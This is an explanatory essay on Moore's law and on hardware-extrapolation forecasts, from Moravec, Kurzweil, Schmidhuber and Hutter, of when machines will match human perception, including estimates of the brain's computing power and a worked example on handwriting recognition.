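# Moore's Law and Whether Machine Pattern Recognition Will Overtake Human Perception

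## What Moore's law measures and what it means to overtake human perception

Moore's law is the observation that the number of components on a computer chip doubles at a regular interval, about every two years in its best-known form. Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, first described the pattern in 1965. For decades, people have used it to argue that if computing hardware keeps improving exponentially, computers must at some point recognise patterns faster and better than humans do. Pattern recognition means assigning an input such as an image or a sound to a category, or finding a structure in it. Examples include naming the animal in a photograph and turning a handwritten line into letters.

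Moore's law concerns the cost of manufacturing chips, which is only indirectly related to how fast a computer recognises anything. The forecast that machines will become "faster and better" than people covers at least four comparisons, which need not all have the same result. Handwriting is a good example because post offices and archives have long used both machines and people to read it.

### What Moore observed

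In 1965 Moore ran research at Fairchild Semiconductor, one of the few companies then making integrated circuits. An integrated circuit puts many transistors, resistors and other components on a single piece of silicon. Manufacturers had previously wired these components together by hand. The trade magazine *Electronics* asked Moore to predict the industry's next ten years. *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965) was his answer, and it began by discussing cost.

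Making and packaging a simple circuit costs about the same whether it holds ten components or twenty, so each added component spreads that cost more thinly. Each one also raises the chance that a defect ruins the whole circuit. Write C for the cost of making one circuit, n for the number of components on it, and Y(n) for the yield, the share of circuits that work. Then:

cost per component = C / (n × Y(n))

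When n is small, the yield barely changes as n grows, so the cost per component falls almost as 1/n. Once n is large, the yield falls faster than n grows, and the cost rises again. Moore tracked the value of n in between that minimizes the cost per component. It was about 50 in 1965 and had been doubling roughly every year. Moore expected it to reach about 1,000 by 1970 and 65,000 by 1975.

Moore based his 1965 prediction on little evidence. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist, points out in *The End of Moore's Law* that the graph had only four real data points, for circuits with 8, 16, 32 and 64 components, plus a single transistor from 1959. Moore recalled in *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law* (1995) that he had not expected the estimate to be very precise. Yet it predicted a thousandfold increase and was off by only a factor of two. By 1975 Intel was preparing a memory chip with some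 32,000 components, according to the chip-printing specialist Chris Mack in IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law*.

In *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (1975), Moore broke the growth down into its causes. Since 1959 the component count had risen about 65,000-fold. Larger chips accounted for a factor of 20 and finer lines for a factor of 32, a combined factor of 640. The remaining factor of about 100 came from what Moore called "circuit and device cleverness", largely the removal of wasted space between components. By 1975 little wasted space was left, and Moore expected cleverness to contribute at most another factor of four. He therefore predicted that the doubling would slow to about once every two years by the end of the decade. But it slowed immediately, because the densely packed memory chips he was counting on to maintain the old pace never reached the market.

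Carver Mead, an engineer at Caltech, named the trend. The Computer History Museum's *1965* describes what followed as a self-fulfilling prophecy, because chipmakers treated the curve as a schedule and organised their research to keep to it.

### What other people mean by Moore's law

By 1995 Moore was mildly complaining that the term "Moore's law" covered almost anything in the semiconductor industry that makes a straight line on a logarithmic plot. *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law*, by Ilkka Tuomi, traces how the term's meaning shifted from the best number of components per chip to processor performance, then to the economics of computing and even to social development. Three of the later meanings matter for a forecast about perception.

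The popular version of Moore's law, in which processor speed doubles every 18 months, comes from David House, an Intel executive who inferred a rate for chip performance from Moore's rate for components. His inference held while smaller transistors were also faster and used less power. That relation broke down in the early 2000s, and Mack wrote in IEEE Spectrum that over the following decade the law was more about cost than performance.

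Another measure is speed per dollar, or price-performance. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) defines it for graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of the computing in AI, as the calculations per second that each inflation-adjusted dollar buys. A chip's speed can rise much more than its speed per dollar. Nvidia's GB300 delivers roughly 200 times the performance of the company's P100 from 2016, but it costs about 5.5 times as much, so Epoch AI, a research institute, puts the gain per dollar at about 37 times. Such figures use the peak speeds in the makers' specifications, and real programs often run well below the peak.

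The last is the total computing power in use, which can grow without any improvement in chips because companies buy more of them. These quantities grow at very different rates. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) gives recent doubling times of 1.7 years for AI chip performance per dollar, 9 months for the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter, and 5.2 months for the computation used to train a leading language model. Anyone who uses the 5.2-month figure in a forecast and calls it Moore's law will get a much earlier date than Moore's own figure would give.

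### The vocabulary of speed and computation

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Latency | The time from the arrival of one input to the answer for that input | A clerk sees an envelope and has keyed in its address four seconds later |
| Throughput | The number of inputs processed per second, whatever the wait for each one | A clerk who reads 900 addresses an hour has a throughput of 0.25 a second |
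| MIPS | Millions of instructions per second | The VAX-11/780, a minicomputer of 1977, ran at about 1 MIPS |
| FLOP/s | Floating-point operations (sums on numbers with a fractional part) per second | A chip that does a trillion such sums a second runs at 10¹² FLOP/s |
| Price-performance | The computing speed that one inflation-adjusted dollar buys | A $1,000 chip at 10¹² FLOP/s gives 10⁹ FLOP/s per dollar |
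| Doubling time (T) | The time in which a growing quantity doubles | Price-performance that quadruples in four years has T = 2 years |
| Training compute | The computation spent once to build a model | All the arithmetic that goes into fitting a handwriting reader to sample pages |
| Inference compute | The computation spent each time the model is used | The arithmetic needed to read one new page |
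| Algorithmic efficiency | How little computation a method needs to reach a given level of performance | A new program reads as accurately as the old one with half the operations |
| Computing gap (G) | The speed needed to match human perception, divided by the speed a machine of a given price has now | A task needs 10¹⁴ FLOP/s and the machine has 10¹², so G = 100 |
| Crossing date | The date at which an extrapolated machine matches the human level on the measure in question | A reader on course to equal typists' error rate in 2030 has a crossing date of 2030 for errors |

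MIPS can be converted to FLOP/s only roughly, and vice versa. An instruction may add two numbers, but it may also fetch a number from memory or jump to another part of the program. In 1959 Jack Gibson of IBM drew up a typical mix of instructions for scientific programs, and only about one in eight was a floating-point operation. Modern AI chips, by contrast, perform many floating-point operations per instruction. Older forecasts about perception tend to use MIPS and newer ones FLOP/s, so a comparison between them can be several times too high or too low from the conversion alone.

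Latency and throughput are easier to confuse, because for a person working alone each determines the other. A clerk who takes four seconds to read an address reads 15 addresses a minute. A machine that works on N inputs at once has a throughput of N divided by its latency, so latency alone doesn't determine throughput. The *MLPerf Mobile Inference Benchmark* (2020), a set of speed tests for phones, therefore measures both. One mode times how long the phone takes to process a single image, as when someone takes a picture and waits for the result. The other measures throughput on a burst of 24,576 images, as when an app sorts a whole album and the order of the results doesn't matter.

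### Four ways to overtake a human reader

In the 1990s, sorting machines at the United States Postal Service (USPS) could read fewer than half of addresses, and by 2024 they could read about 99 percent, according to USPS's *The Postal Service's digital detectives are marking a milestone* (2024). The machines send images of the rest to a centre in Salt Lake City, where more than 730 employees process about 2.3 million images a day. One clerk there processes around 900 an hour, according to a supervisor in USPS's *On the Job*.

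Suppose someone now offers the service a new reading program that takes ten seconds over each address but handles 1,000 addresses at a time. Whether it has overtaken the clerk depends on whether we measure time per answer or inputs per second. The clerk takes less time per answer, at four seconds, and much of that is typing, since the recognition itself takes a person well under a second. But the program reads 100 addresses a second, which is 400 times the clerk's rate of one every four seconds.

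Throughput is the easiest of the four contests for a machine to win, and the least informative by itself. Adding a second computer or a second clerk doubles throughput but leaves latency unchanged. The Salt Lake City staff, for example, together read about 27 images a second around the clock. A claim about inputs per second means little without the number of machines or the amount of money involved.

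That lowers the cost per answer. At an assumed wage of $20 an hour, the clerk's 900 images cost a little over 2 cents each. Gemini 3 Pro, a general-purpose model that Google released in November 2025, could transcribe a whole page of old handwriting for about 1 cent, according to a historian's newsletter article, Generative History's *Gemini 3 Solves Handwriting Recognition and it's a Bitter Lesson*. The machine is plainly cheaper for this kind of work. But the cent is a market price, which changes for reasons other than better chips. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Progress* that the price of a given level of performance on AI tests has been falling by a factor of five to ten a year, far faster than chip price-performance improves.

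Most people take "better" to mean fewer errors, which is the hardest claim to settle. Generative History ran Gemini 3 Pro ten times over 50 English documents from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. The model got 1.67 percent of characters wrong when every deviation from the correct text counted. Most of the deviations were minor, such as a comma for a full stop or a capital for a small letter, and without them the rate was 0.69 percent. Experienced typists in a 1980s study averaged 0.95 percent, so the model did worse than they did when every deviation counted and better when the minor ones were excluded.

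Neither comparison is quite fair. The typists were copying typewritten text, which is far easier to read than an old letter, so their error rate on these documents would have been higher. But 68 percent of human errors in such work are slips of the fingers, such as hitting the neighbouring key, which don't measure how well the typist read the text. Most of the model's errors replace what the writer put down with something more probable, for instance by correcting a misspelling that a historian would want to keep. A typist and a model with the same error rate can therefore be useful for quite different jobs.

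*Unlocking the Archives* (Humphries, Leddy and colleagues, 2024) found language models more accurate, faster and cheaper than specialised handwriting software. All three gains were over other software, so they don't settle whether machines overtake human perception.

Improving a system on one of the four measures can also make it worse on another. Reddi, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *MLPerf Inference Benchmark*, note that engineers sometimes give up accuracy to get lower latency, higher throughput or lower cost. Their tests include two programs that sort photographs into categories. The heavier one uses 8.2 billion operations per photograph and picks the right category 76.5 percent of the time, while the lighter one uses about a seventh as many and is right 71.7 percent of the time. Reddi and colleagues consider it sensible to give up one percent of accuracy to halve the cost of finding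 cat pictures, but risky to do so for a car that has to notice pedestrians. Developers can therefore often choose which measure to favor, and a machine that passes human level on one may have given up performance on the other three.

### Why perception looked like the hard case

Recognition proved harder than early AI researchers expected. By the 1960s they had programs that proved theorems, solved algebra problems and played checkers, all of which people find hard, and many assumed that seeing would soon follow. The IBM 1287 seemed to support this assumption, since in the mid-1960s it could already read ten digits and five letters if people wrote them in special boxes on a card. Reading ordinary handwriting took about sixty more years, because people join and deform the same 26 letters in so many ways.

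The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that it was fairly easy to make computers perform at adult level on intelligence tests or at checkers, but difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. He attributed this difference, now called Moravec's paradox, to evolution. Natural selection has been improving animal senses for hundreds of millions of years, and the resulting machinery is large, efficient and unconscious, so seeing feels effortless. Abstract reasoning is perhaps 100,000 years old. It feels hard because people are bad at it, which also makes it easy for a machine to match.

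The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that Moravec's paradox describes which problems AI researchers find worth working on, and can't be used to predict which ones will turn out easy or hard. His objection is reasonable, because tasks that are easy for both people and machines, or hard for both, attract little attention and drop out of the comparison.

Moravec also concluded that if sight relies on an enormous amount of evolved machinery, computers may see badly mainly because they are too slow. The hardware forecast depends much more on this conclusion than on the paradox. Moravec was already arguing in the 1970s that AI lacked raw computing power. On this view, the gap between machine and human perception is a measurable shortage of computing power, which will eventually close as computation becomes cheaper and more plentiful.

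## The extrapolation written as a calculation

If computing power grows at a known rate, anyone can calculate when this shortage will end. People recognise things with a brain, which is limited in size and does a limited amount of computing each second. Brains are no faster now than they were in 1960. But the computing speed that a given sum of money buys grows by a steady multiple, such as a doubling every two years, and anything that keeps doubling eventually passes any fixed number. Ten doublings after a machine draws level with people, the same money buys a machine about a thousand times faster than a person.

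### The formula

Suppose that matching human perception takes a computing speed of R, and that a machine at some chosen price runs at speed S today. If speed at that price doubles every T years, then after t years it will be S × 2^(t/T). The machine draws level when this equals R. Dividing both sides by S leaves 2^(t/T) = R/S, and R/S is the computing gap, G. Taking logarithms to base 2 gives the wait:

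years to crossing = T × log₂(G)

The term log₂(G) is the number of doublings it takes to close the gap. A gap of 8 takes three doublings, a gap of a million about 20, and a gap of a trillion about 40. Any finite gap takes a finite number of doublings, so if the doubling time T stays constant, the wait is always finite, and it is often shorter than people expect. If T is 18 months, a millionfold gap closes in about 30 years and a trillionfold gap in about 60.

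### Moravec's figures

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, supplied numbers for both ends of the gap. By 1998 a typical AI or robotics program had about 500 MIPS to run on. He put the human brain at about 100 million MIPS by scaling up from the retina, a step he called a "risky extrapolation" in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (2000). Then:

G = 100,000,000 / 500 = 200,000

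log₂(200,000) ≈ 17.6 doublings

According to Moravec, computer capacity doubled every 24 months after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s and every 12 months by the late 1990s. The 17.6 doublings would take about 35 years at the first pace, 26 at the second and 18 at the third. Moravec expected cheap machines to have the necessary power in the 2020s, which fits an average doubling time of roughly 15 to 21 months.

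The table gives the crossing date for his requirement and for three others, always starting from 500 MIPS in 1998.

| Speed needed | Gap (G) | Doublings | T = 12 months | T = 18 months | T = 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million MIPS | 20,000 | 14.3 | 2012 | 2019 | 2027 |
| 100 million MIPS | 200,000 | 17.6 | 2016 | 2024 | 2033 |
| 1 billion MIPS | 2 million | 20.9 | 2019 | 2029 | 2040 |
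| 10 billion MIPS | 20 million | 24.3 | 2022 | 2034 | 2047 |

Each tenfold error in G moves the date by 3.3 doublings, or about five years at 18 months per doubling. This makes the forecast hard to refute by disputing estimates of the brain's computing power. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), Anders Sandberg thought Moravec's requirement might be 10 to 100 times too low. Even then, the crossing comes only five to ten years later. The requirement might also be too high for perception alone, because it covers the whole brain. If perception takes a quarter of the brain's computing, the crossing comes two doublings, or three years, sooner.

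In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) ran the same calculation for the world's fastest supercomputer, which did 1.5 trillion operations a second in December 1997. For the brain, he used a range of 10¹⁴ (Moravec's figure) to 10¹⁷ operations a second. The fastest supercomputer would match the brain between 2004 and 2008 using the low figure, and between 2015 and 2024 using the high one. The thousandfold range for the brain thus shifted the date by 10 to 15 years.

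The doubling time, T, matters much more. Doubling T doubles the whole wait, just as squaring G would. In Moravec's example, a forecaster who assumes a doubling time of 12 months when it is really 24 is as far off as one who underestimates the brain's computing power by a factor of 200,000.

G also depends on the price of the machine, so spending k times as much shortens the wait by T × log₂(k) years. In a reply to Hanson, Moravec imagined 1,000 researchers, each with a 100-MIPS computer, in a world where the cost of computing halves every year. Their computers reach 100 million MIPS in year 20. Firing half the researchers and doubling the computing power of the rest brings this forward by one year, and firing seven-eighths of them brings it forward by three. With ten researchers left, each using a machine that costs $10 million a year, the computers reach that power in year 14. Moravec doubted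 that ten people could make all the necessary discoveries by then.

Moravec's most optimistic forecast depended on heavy spending. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, from the 1970s, he thought that a millionfold gap could close in ten years. Without increased spending, speed per dollar would have to double every six months to achieve that. But in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalled that he had in mind an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme, which would connect a million single-chip computers for a few billion dollars.

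The money never came. By Moravec's account, general computing power grew a hundred-thousandfold between 1960 and 1990, yet AI programs kept running at about 1 MIPS because laboratories used the falling prices to buy cheaper computers for more people. So T can be small for the industry while the machines used in a particular field hardly improve.

### If growth slows or stops

The crossing doesn't actually require a constant T. Suppose the first doubling takes 18 months and each one after that takes 10 percent longer than the last. With n = log₂(G) doublings to get through, the wait becomes:

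years to crossing = T × (1.1ⁿ − 1) / 0.1

For Moravec's gap, this takes about 65 years instead of 26, so the crossing moves from 2024 to 2063. The slowdown would be easy to miss at first, since the first five doublings take nine years instead of seven and a half. By the end, a single doubling takes more than seven years. This growth is no longer exponential, but it would eventually close any finite gap.

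With a ceiling on improvement, by contrast, the machine may never reach the speed it needs. If computers can improve only another 100,000-fold and the gap is 200,000-fold, the machine stops at half that speed. A buyer could still close the remaining gap by buying two machines, but not by waiting.

Bostrom accepted that Moore's law must eventually fail, because physics limits how densely matter can store and process information. He also thought the law had little predictive power beyond about 15 years, and Moravec's gap takes 26 years to close at one doubling every 18 months. Moravec's forecast needs only 17.6 doublings, so it could still be right even though no exponential lasts forever, as critics sometimes point out, provided the ceiling is above G. The brain is some evidence that it is, since it does this much computing in a small space on little power, but it doesn't prove that a silicon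 chip can do the same for $1,000.

### The assumptions behind the formula

The calculation relies on five assumptions:

1. The human requirement is known and fixed.
2. The doubling time is constant.
3. Extra operations become faster answers.
4. The machine needs no more operations than the brain does.
5. Speed is what machines lack.

A wrong estimate of the computing power needed to match the brain changes only the date of the crossing, provided the true requirement is finite and doesn't grow as fast as the machines do. The same is true if a machine needs more operations than a brain. Moravec noted that a general-purpose computer may use ten or more times the resources of a machine specialised for one task. With a doubling time of 18 months, a factor of ten delays the crossing by five years, and a program that wastes 999 of every 1,000 operations delays it by 15 years. A longer doubling time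 also delays the crossing but doesn't prevent it, as long as the total improvement reaches G.

Performing more operations per second may not produce answers proportionally faster. Moravec assumed it would when he wrote that 10,000 MIPS would be enough to find three-dimensional objects in clutter, because existing programs did it in about an hour at 10 MIPS. A thousandfold increase in speed would cut an hour to 3.6 seconds only if the running time fell in exact proportion.

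The computer scientist Jaron Lanier objected that few essential algorithms require work that grows only in proportion to the size of the problem. Kurzweil replied in Edge's *One Half an Argument*. If the work grows with the square of the number of pixels, a computer four times as fast can process only twice as many pixels in the same time. This doesn't matter for a photograph of fixed size, but it does if better recognition requires larger images. Suppose the rate of useful answers rises only as the square root of computing speed. The number of doublings needed then doubles, and Moravec's 26 years become 53. That changes only the date. But if part of the delay never shrinks, and that part alone is longer than a person takes to answer, the machine will never answer sooner than a person, though it could still give more answers in the same time.

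"Eventually" depends most heavily on the idea that speed is what machines lack. A faster computer running the same program gives the same answers sooner, including the same mistakes. John McCarthy, a founder of AI and Moravec's adviser, thought in the 1970s that existing computers were already fast enough for human-level intelligence. He believed the field lacked theory, and joked that it needed two Newtons and three Einsteins. If he was right, G was already below 1 and its logarithm was negative, which put the hardware crossing in the past. The formula could not then be used to predict when machines would learn to see.

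Hanson raised a similar objection in 1998. Moravec's examples of progress that tracked computer speed were chess, image analysis, and speech and handwriting recognition. Many AI researchers had avoided these fields because they believed slow processors were limiting progress there. They had chosen problems where the difficulty was how much a program knew, and Hanson saw no reason why faster chips should solve those. Moravec replied that computing power determined the rate of progress under the conditions of the time, but he conceded that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers suddenly got vastly more of it. Hanson's objection weakens forecasts of general intelligence more than forecasts about recognition, because even the researchers who doubted that speed would solve the problems in their own fields agreed that a lack of it was holding back recognition.

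Faster hardware gives quicker answers more readily than more accurate ones. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, points out that many AI algorithms produce better results with more computation. Some can reach the best possible answer in simple, well-defined search and planning problems, but in learning problems, which include most recognition, the algorithms tend to level off short of it. The hardware forecasters mostly knew this. Moravec expected the computing power by about 2030, but in Scientific American's *Rise of the Robots* he predicted machines with human intellectual abilities for 2040.

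### Kurzweil's accelerating returns

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2001) plotted the calculations per second that $1,000 bought on 49 machines from across the twentieth century. That number doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years from then until 1966, and about every year by 2001. Kurzweil accepted that every particular technology levels off, and he expected Moore's law to end by 2019. But he thought overall growth would continue, because a new technology had taken over each time the previous one leveled off, from electromechanical calculators through relays, vacuum tubes and transistors to integrated circuits. He expected three-dimensional circuits to come next.

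Kurzweil set out the mathematics in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005). Let V be the computing speed that a dollar buys and W the stock of knowledge about building computers. He assumed that V is proportional to W. He also assumed that W grows in proportion to V, since engineers use today's computers to design the next ones. Together these give:

dW/dt = kW

The solution is ordinary exponential growth, with a constant doubling time of ln(2)/k. Kurzweil then added that spending on computing also grows exponentially, at a rate c:

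dW/dt = k × e^(ct) × W

Now the growth rate itself grows exponentially, and the doubling time keeps shrinking. With T shrinking, the wait is shorter than T × log₂(G).

The equations depend on the assumption that the rate of new knowledge stays proportional to computing speed. If the easy discoveries run out, k falls and the doubling time lengthens again. The historical evidence is also weaker than the smooth curve suggests, because it consists of four transitions between technologies. Hutter also cautions readers about how Kurzweil selected the data for his graphs.

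Kurzweil put the brain at 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second, about 200 times Moravec's figure. Reaching it would take seven or eight more doublings, yet Kurzweil expected a $1,000 machine to do so in 2023, well within Moravec's decade. His shrinking doubling time made up some of the difference. He also assumed that the calculations needed to imitate neurons would be at least 100 times cheaper than conventional ones, which he estimated would save about six years. The two forecasts therefore gave similar dates despite using very different assumptions. Kurzweil, too, called the hardware necessary but not sufficient, and expected much of the software to come from scanning and copying the brain.

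### Schmidhuber's version without new algorithms

In *2006: Celebrating 75 Years of AI*, the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber (2006) made a narrower claim that applies more directly to recognition. He extrapolated a thousandfold gain in speed per decade, or about one doubling a year, and concluded that computers would be at least a million times faster by 2031. He expected many tasks that were hard for the software of 2006 to become easy "without even fundamentally changing the algorithms", including factory pattern recognition jobs still done by people.

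Recent history supported Schmidhuber's extrapolation. He wrote that in the 1990s and 2000s, fairly simple but computationally intensive methods for speech recognition and computer vision had started to work on ordinary PCs, mainly because PCs had become about 1,000 times more powerful within a decade. He saw few fundamental breakthroughs in the algorithms over the same period.

For a single task, this version defines G as the time an existing program takes divided by the time the job allows. An engineer can measure both, so the calculation doesn't need an estimate of the brain's computing power. If a program takes 1,000 seconds to inspect a part correctly and the production line allows one second, the gap is 1,000. It closes in ten doublings, or ten years at Schmidhuber's pace. This works only if the program already gives the right answer when it has enough time, and in 2006 many recognition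 programs didn't. For those, Schmidhuber relied on a separate prediction that theory and practical software would keep up with the hardware.

### Hutter and machines that design computers

Hutter starts from the usual extrapolation, in which computing power doubles every 1.5 years, the brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, and a single computer catches up in 20 to 30 years, between about 2032 and 2042. That is 13 to 20 doublings, which implies that the brain starts with 10,000 to a million times the computing power of a single computer.

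Hutter then takes up an argument that the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. Suppose that researchers need two years of work to double the speed of computers. Once machines can do that research as well as people, every doubling also doubles the speed of the researchers. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year, and the one after that takes six months:

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

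In the calculation, computing speed becomes infinite after four years. Hutter expects the laws of physics to prevent that, and says engineering difficulties may end the process well before any physical limit. The calculation also requires every step to speed up along with the designers. Hutter imagines machines running the chip factories as well, but faster thinking doesn't make silicon crystals grow faster.

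Even if all of this works, the full acceleration begins only when machines match human researchers. Machines that do part of the research might shorten T somewhat before then, but most of the gain would come too late to affect the first crossing. It would help only with the kinds of perception at which machines were still worse than people once they could design computers as well as people do.

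## Estimates of the computing power behind human vision

Every crossing date depends on R, the computing speed that human perception requires, which has to be estimated. Moravec based his estimate on the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. The retina is part of the brain, but researchers can reach it easily and understand it better than most other parts. Robot vision programs were also doing some of the same work, so Moravec could count the instructions a computer needs for a small piece of the brain's work and scale up that count to estimate R.

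### From one retina to a whole brain

In Moravec's description, the retina has about 100 million neurons. Light-sensitive cells pass signals through intermediate layers to about a million ganglion cells, whose fibres form the optic nerve. Each fibre carries information about one small patch of the image: a difference in brightness between neighbouring points, which marks an edge, or between one moment and the next, which marks motion. The calculation is:

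1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 images a second = 1,000,000,000 instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS

The figure of 100 instructions per detection came from Moravec's experience with robot vision. Ten images a second is roughly the rate at which people stop seeing separate pictures. Moravec acknowledged that people notice flicker up to about 50 flashes a second, and using that rate instead would make his estimate five times larger.

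A human brain has a volume of about 1,500 cubic centimetres, which Moravec took to be 100,000 times that of the retina. Multiplying his estimate of 1,000 MIPS for the retina by 100,000 gives 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions a second. That is only 1,000 instructions a second for each of the brain's 100 billion neurons. Moravec conceded that this was probably too few to simulate a real neuron, which can fire 1,000 precisely timed pulses a second. He assumed very efficient programs that reproduce what a group of about a thousand neurons does together, without modelling each cell.

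Moravec's earlier estimates were lower. In the 1970s, he compared switching operations in the brain with those in computer circuits and got about 10¹² operations a second. In the mid-1980s, he based his estimate on the retina instead, because its function was known and he could compare it with equivalent steps in computer vision. He scaled up by the number of neurons and got 10¹³. In the 1990s, he kept the retina at 1,000 MIPS but scaled by volume, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. This raised the estimate tenfold, to 10¹⁴.

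Moravec's forecast date hardly changed. In the 1980s he expected a $10,000 computer to reach 10¹³ by about 2020 or 2030, and in the 1990s he expected a $1,000 computer to reach 10¹⁴ by about 2030. Ten times the speed at a tenth of the price requires 100 times as much computing power per dollar, which adds ten years at 18 months per doubling. But his updated data showed computing costs falling faster than before, which roughly offset the delay.

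### The Deep Blue yardstick

Moravec checked his brain estimate against chess. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second on specialised chips. Chess programs on ordinary computers used about 16,000 instructions per position, so an ordinary computer would have needed about 3 million MIPS to match it. That is 1/30 of Moravec's figure for the brain. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brainpower to chess at 1/30 efficiency, and concluded that the close match supported the retina estimate.

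This is weak support, because nobody measured Kasparov's efficiency. The 1/30 is the ratio of the two numbers Moravec was comparing. If the brain ran 10¹³ instructions a second, the efficiency would be about 1/3, and at 10¹⁶ it would be about 1/3,000. Either seems believable for an organ that didn't evolve to play chess. Moravec put a person's general-purpose calculating ability at under a millionth of a MIPS, or less than one instruction a second, so by the same reasoning the brain's efficiency at arithmetic is below one in 100 trillion. At most, Deep Blue is evidence against brain estimates well below 3 million MIPS, and only if no program could have played as well with less computing power.

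Moravec also compared the brain's speed with its memory. If each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses, the junctions between neurons, stores about one byte, the brain holds 100 million megabytes. That is one megabyte for each MIPS in his speed estimate, the usual ratio in computers. But he attributed the ratio in computers to customers repeatedly weighing whether to spend their next dollar on speed or memory, an explanation that does not apply to a brain shaped by evolution. He also noted that video processors and data archives depart widely from the ratio.

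### Counting synapses and spikes

Another way to estimate R is to count the brain's activity without asking what each part does. Neurons signal to one another mainly by electrical pulses called spikes, which pass from cell to cell at the synapses. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts for *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). He calls this counting approach the mechanistic method, and he calls Moravec's approach, which starts from a task computers can already do, the functional method.

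The mechanistic calculation starts with 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, each receiving 0.1 to 1 spike a second, for a total of 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spike arrivals a second. A very simple model uses one operation per arrival, to add the spike's effect to the receiving neuron. Carlsmith allows up to 100 operations, to cover more realistic synapses and some models of learning. The result is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Working out when each neuron fires takes a similar amount of computation, from 100 FLOP/s per neuron in a very simple model to a million in one that represents the flow of ions through the cell membrane.

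This range depends on doing arithmetic for a synapse only when a spike arrives. A simulation that updates every synapse each millisecond needs 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, even at one operation per update. Counting spikes can also miss signals sent without them. In a comment on jrohwer's *Potential for computers to be as intelligent as humans*, a post on a university teaching site, the neurobiologist Paul Grobstein pointed out that only one of the retina's five cell types, the ganglion cells, fires spikes. A spike count would therefore miss much of the processing in the retina, the tissue that Moravec used.

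Dendrites, the branches on which a neuron receives its signals, might raise the total much further. Beniaguev and colleagues trained an artificial neural network to predict the output of a detailed model of a single cortical neuron. The network needed seven layers, and Carlsmith estimates that running it would take about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. A hundred billion such neurons would need 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. When the researchers removed the currents from one type of receptor from the model neuron, a network with a single hidden layer was enough.

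Carlsmith doesn't treat this as strong evidence, partly because a more thorough search might find a smaller network. Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to Carlsmith's employer, also offered an argument for a low estimate. If a neuron adds up 1,000 inputs at one operation each and then applies a threshold-like function that takes ten, it uses 1,010 operations. Giving it ten dendritic branches, each with its own function, raises the total only to 1,120. Because dendrites form a tree, the number of branches that combine signals can't exceed the number of inputs, so the total can rise at most about elevenfold. The argument is weaker for a model that does arithmetic only when spikes arrive, because it may need to update the branches at every time step.

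According to *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* (2022), Kurzweil estimated that simulating the brain's components would take 10¹⁹ calculations a second, based on 10¹⁶ synaptic events a second and 1,000 calculations for each. He considered 10¹⁶ calculations a second enough to reproduce what the brain's regions do.

### Simulating a brain in detail

Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, set a more demanding goal of making a working copy of a human brain, including its internal processes. The computing required depends on how much biological detail the copy has to include. Grace (2015), writing for the research group AI Impacts, lists their figures for the three levels of detail that participants in their workshop considered most plausible. The dates are the earliest at which Sandberg and Bostrom expected $1 million to buy enough computing.

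| Level of detail | What the simulation follows | FLOP/s | Date, supercomputer trend | Date, ordinary computer trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spiking neural network | The firing of each neuron and its effects through synapses | 10¹⁸ | 2019 | 2042 |
| Electrophysiology | The electrical behaviour of cells in detail | 10²² | 2033 | 2068 |
| Metabolome | The chemistry inside cells as well | 10²⁵ | 2044 | 2087 |

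The highest estimate is ten million times the lowest, a difference of about 23 doublings. These doublings would take 25 years on the supercomputer trend and 45 years on the trend for ordinary computers, based on Sandberg and Bostrom's dates.

The wider range in their 2008 report ran from 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ FLOP/s. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, still call the requirement "radically uncertain", because neuroscientists don't yet know how much detail a faithful copy needs. They work through two example models without claiming that either is detailed enough. One treats each neuron as a single point that adds up its inputs until it fires. The other divides each neuron into five electrical compartments and lets synapses strengthen or weaken briefly with use. Neither can form new long-term memories. They estimate that a cluster of 100,000 AI chips,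 with a theoretical peak above 10²⁰ FLOP/s, could run even the more complex model for a whole human brain.

Zanichelli and colleagues also show that the amount of computation a simulation needs depends heavily on when it does its updates. Conventional simulations update every neuron and synapse about every 0.1 milliseconds. Updating synapses only when spikes arrive cuts the computation by several orders of magnitude, because synapses account for most of it. The reduction is smaller in dense, active networks. Moving data between chips may also limit the simulation more than arithmetic does, so a machine with enough FLOP/s could still run it too slowly.

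### Carlsmith's upper limit and overall estimate

Carlsmith also used physics to estimate an upper limit. Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information. The brain runs on about 20 watts, enough for at most about 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second at body temperature. If each erasure contributes no more to the brain's computation than one floating-point operation contributes to a computer's, matching the brain takes at most about 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s.

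Landauer's principle doesn't guarantee that condition, since a computer can in theory do a great deal of computation while erasing very few bits. Carlsmith relies instead on experts who thought the brain was far too wasteful of energy to compute this way. A single spike in the cortex, for example, uses more than ten billion times the minimum energy that Landauer's principle sets for erasing one bit.

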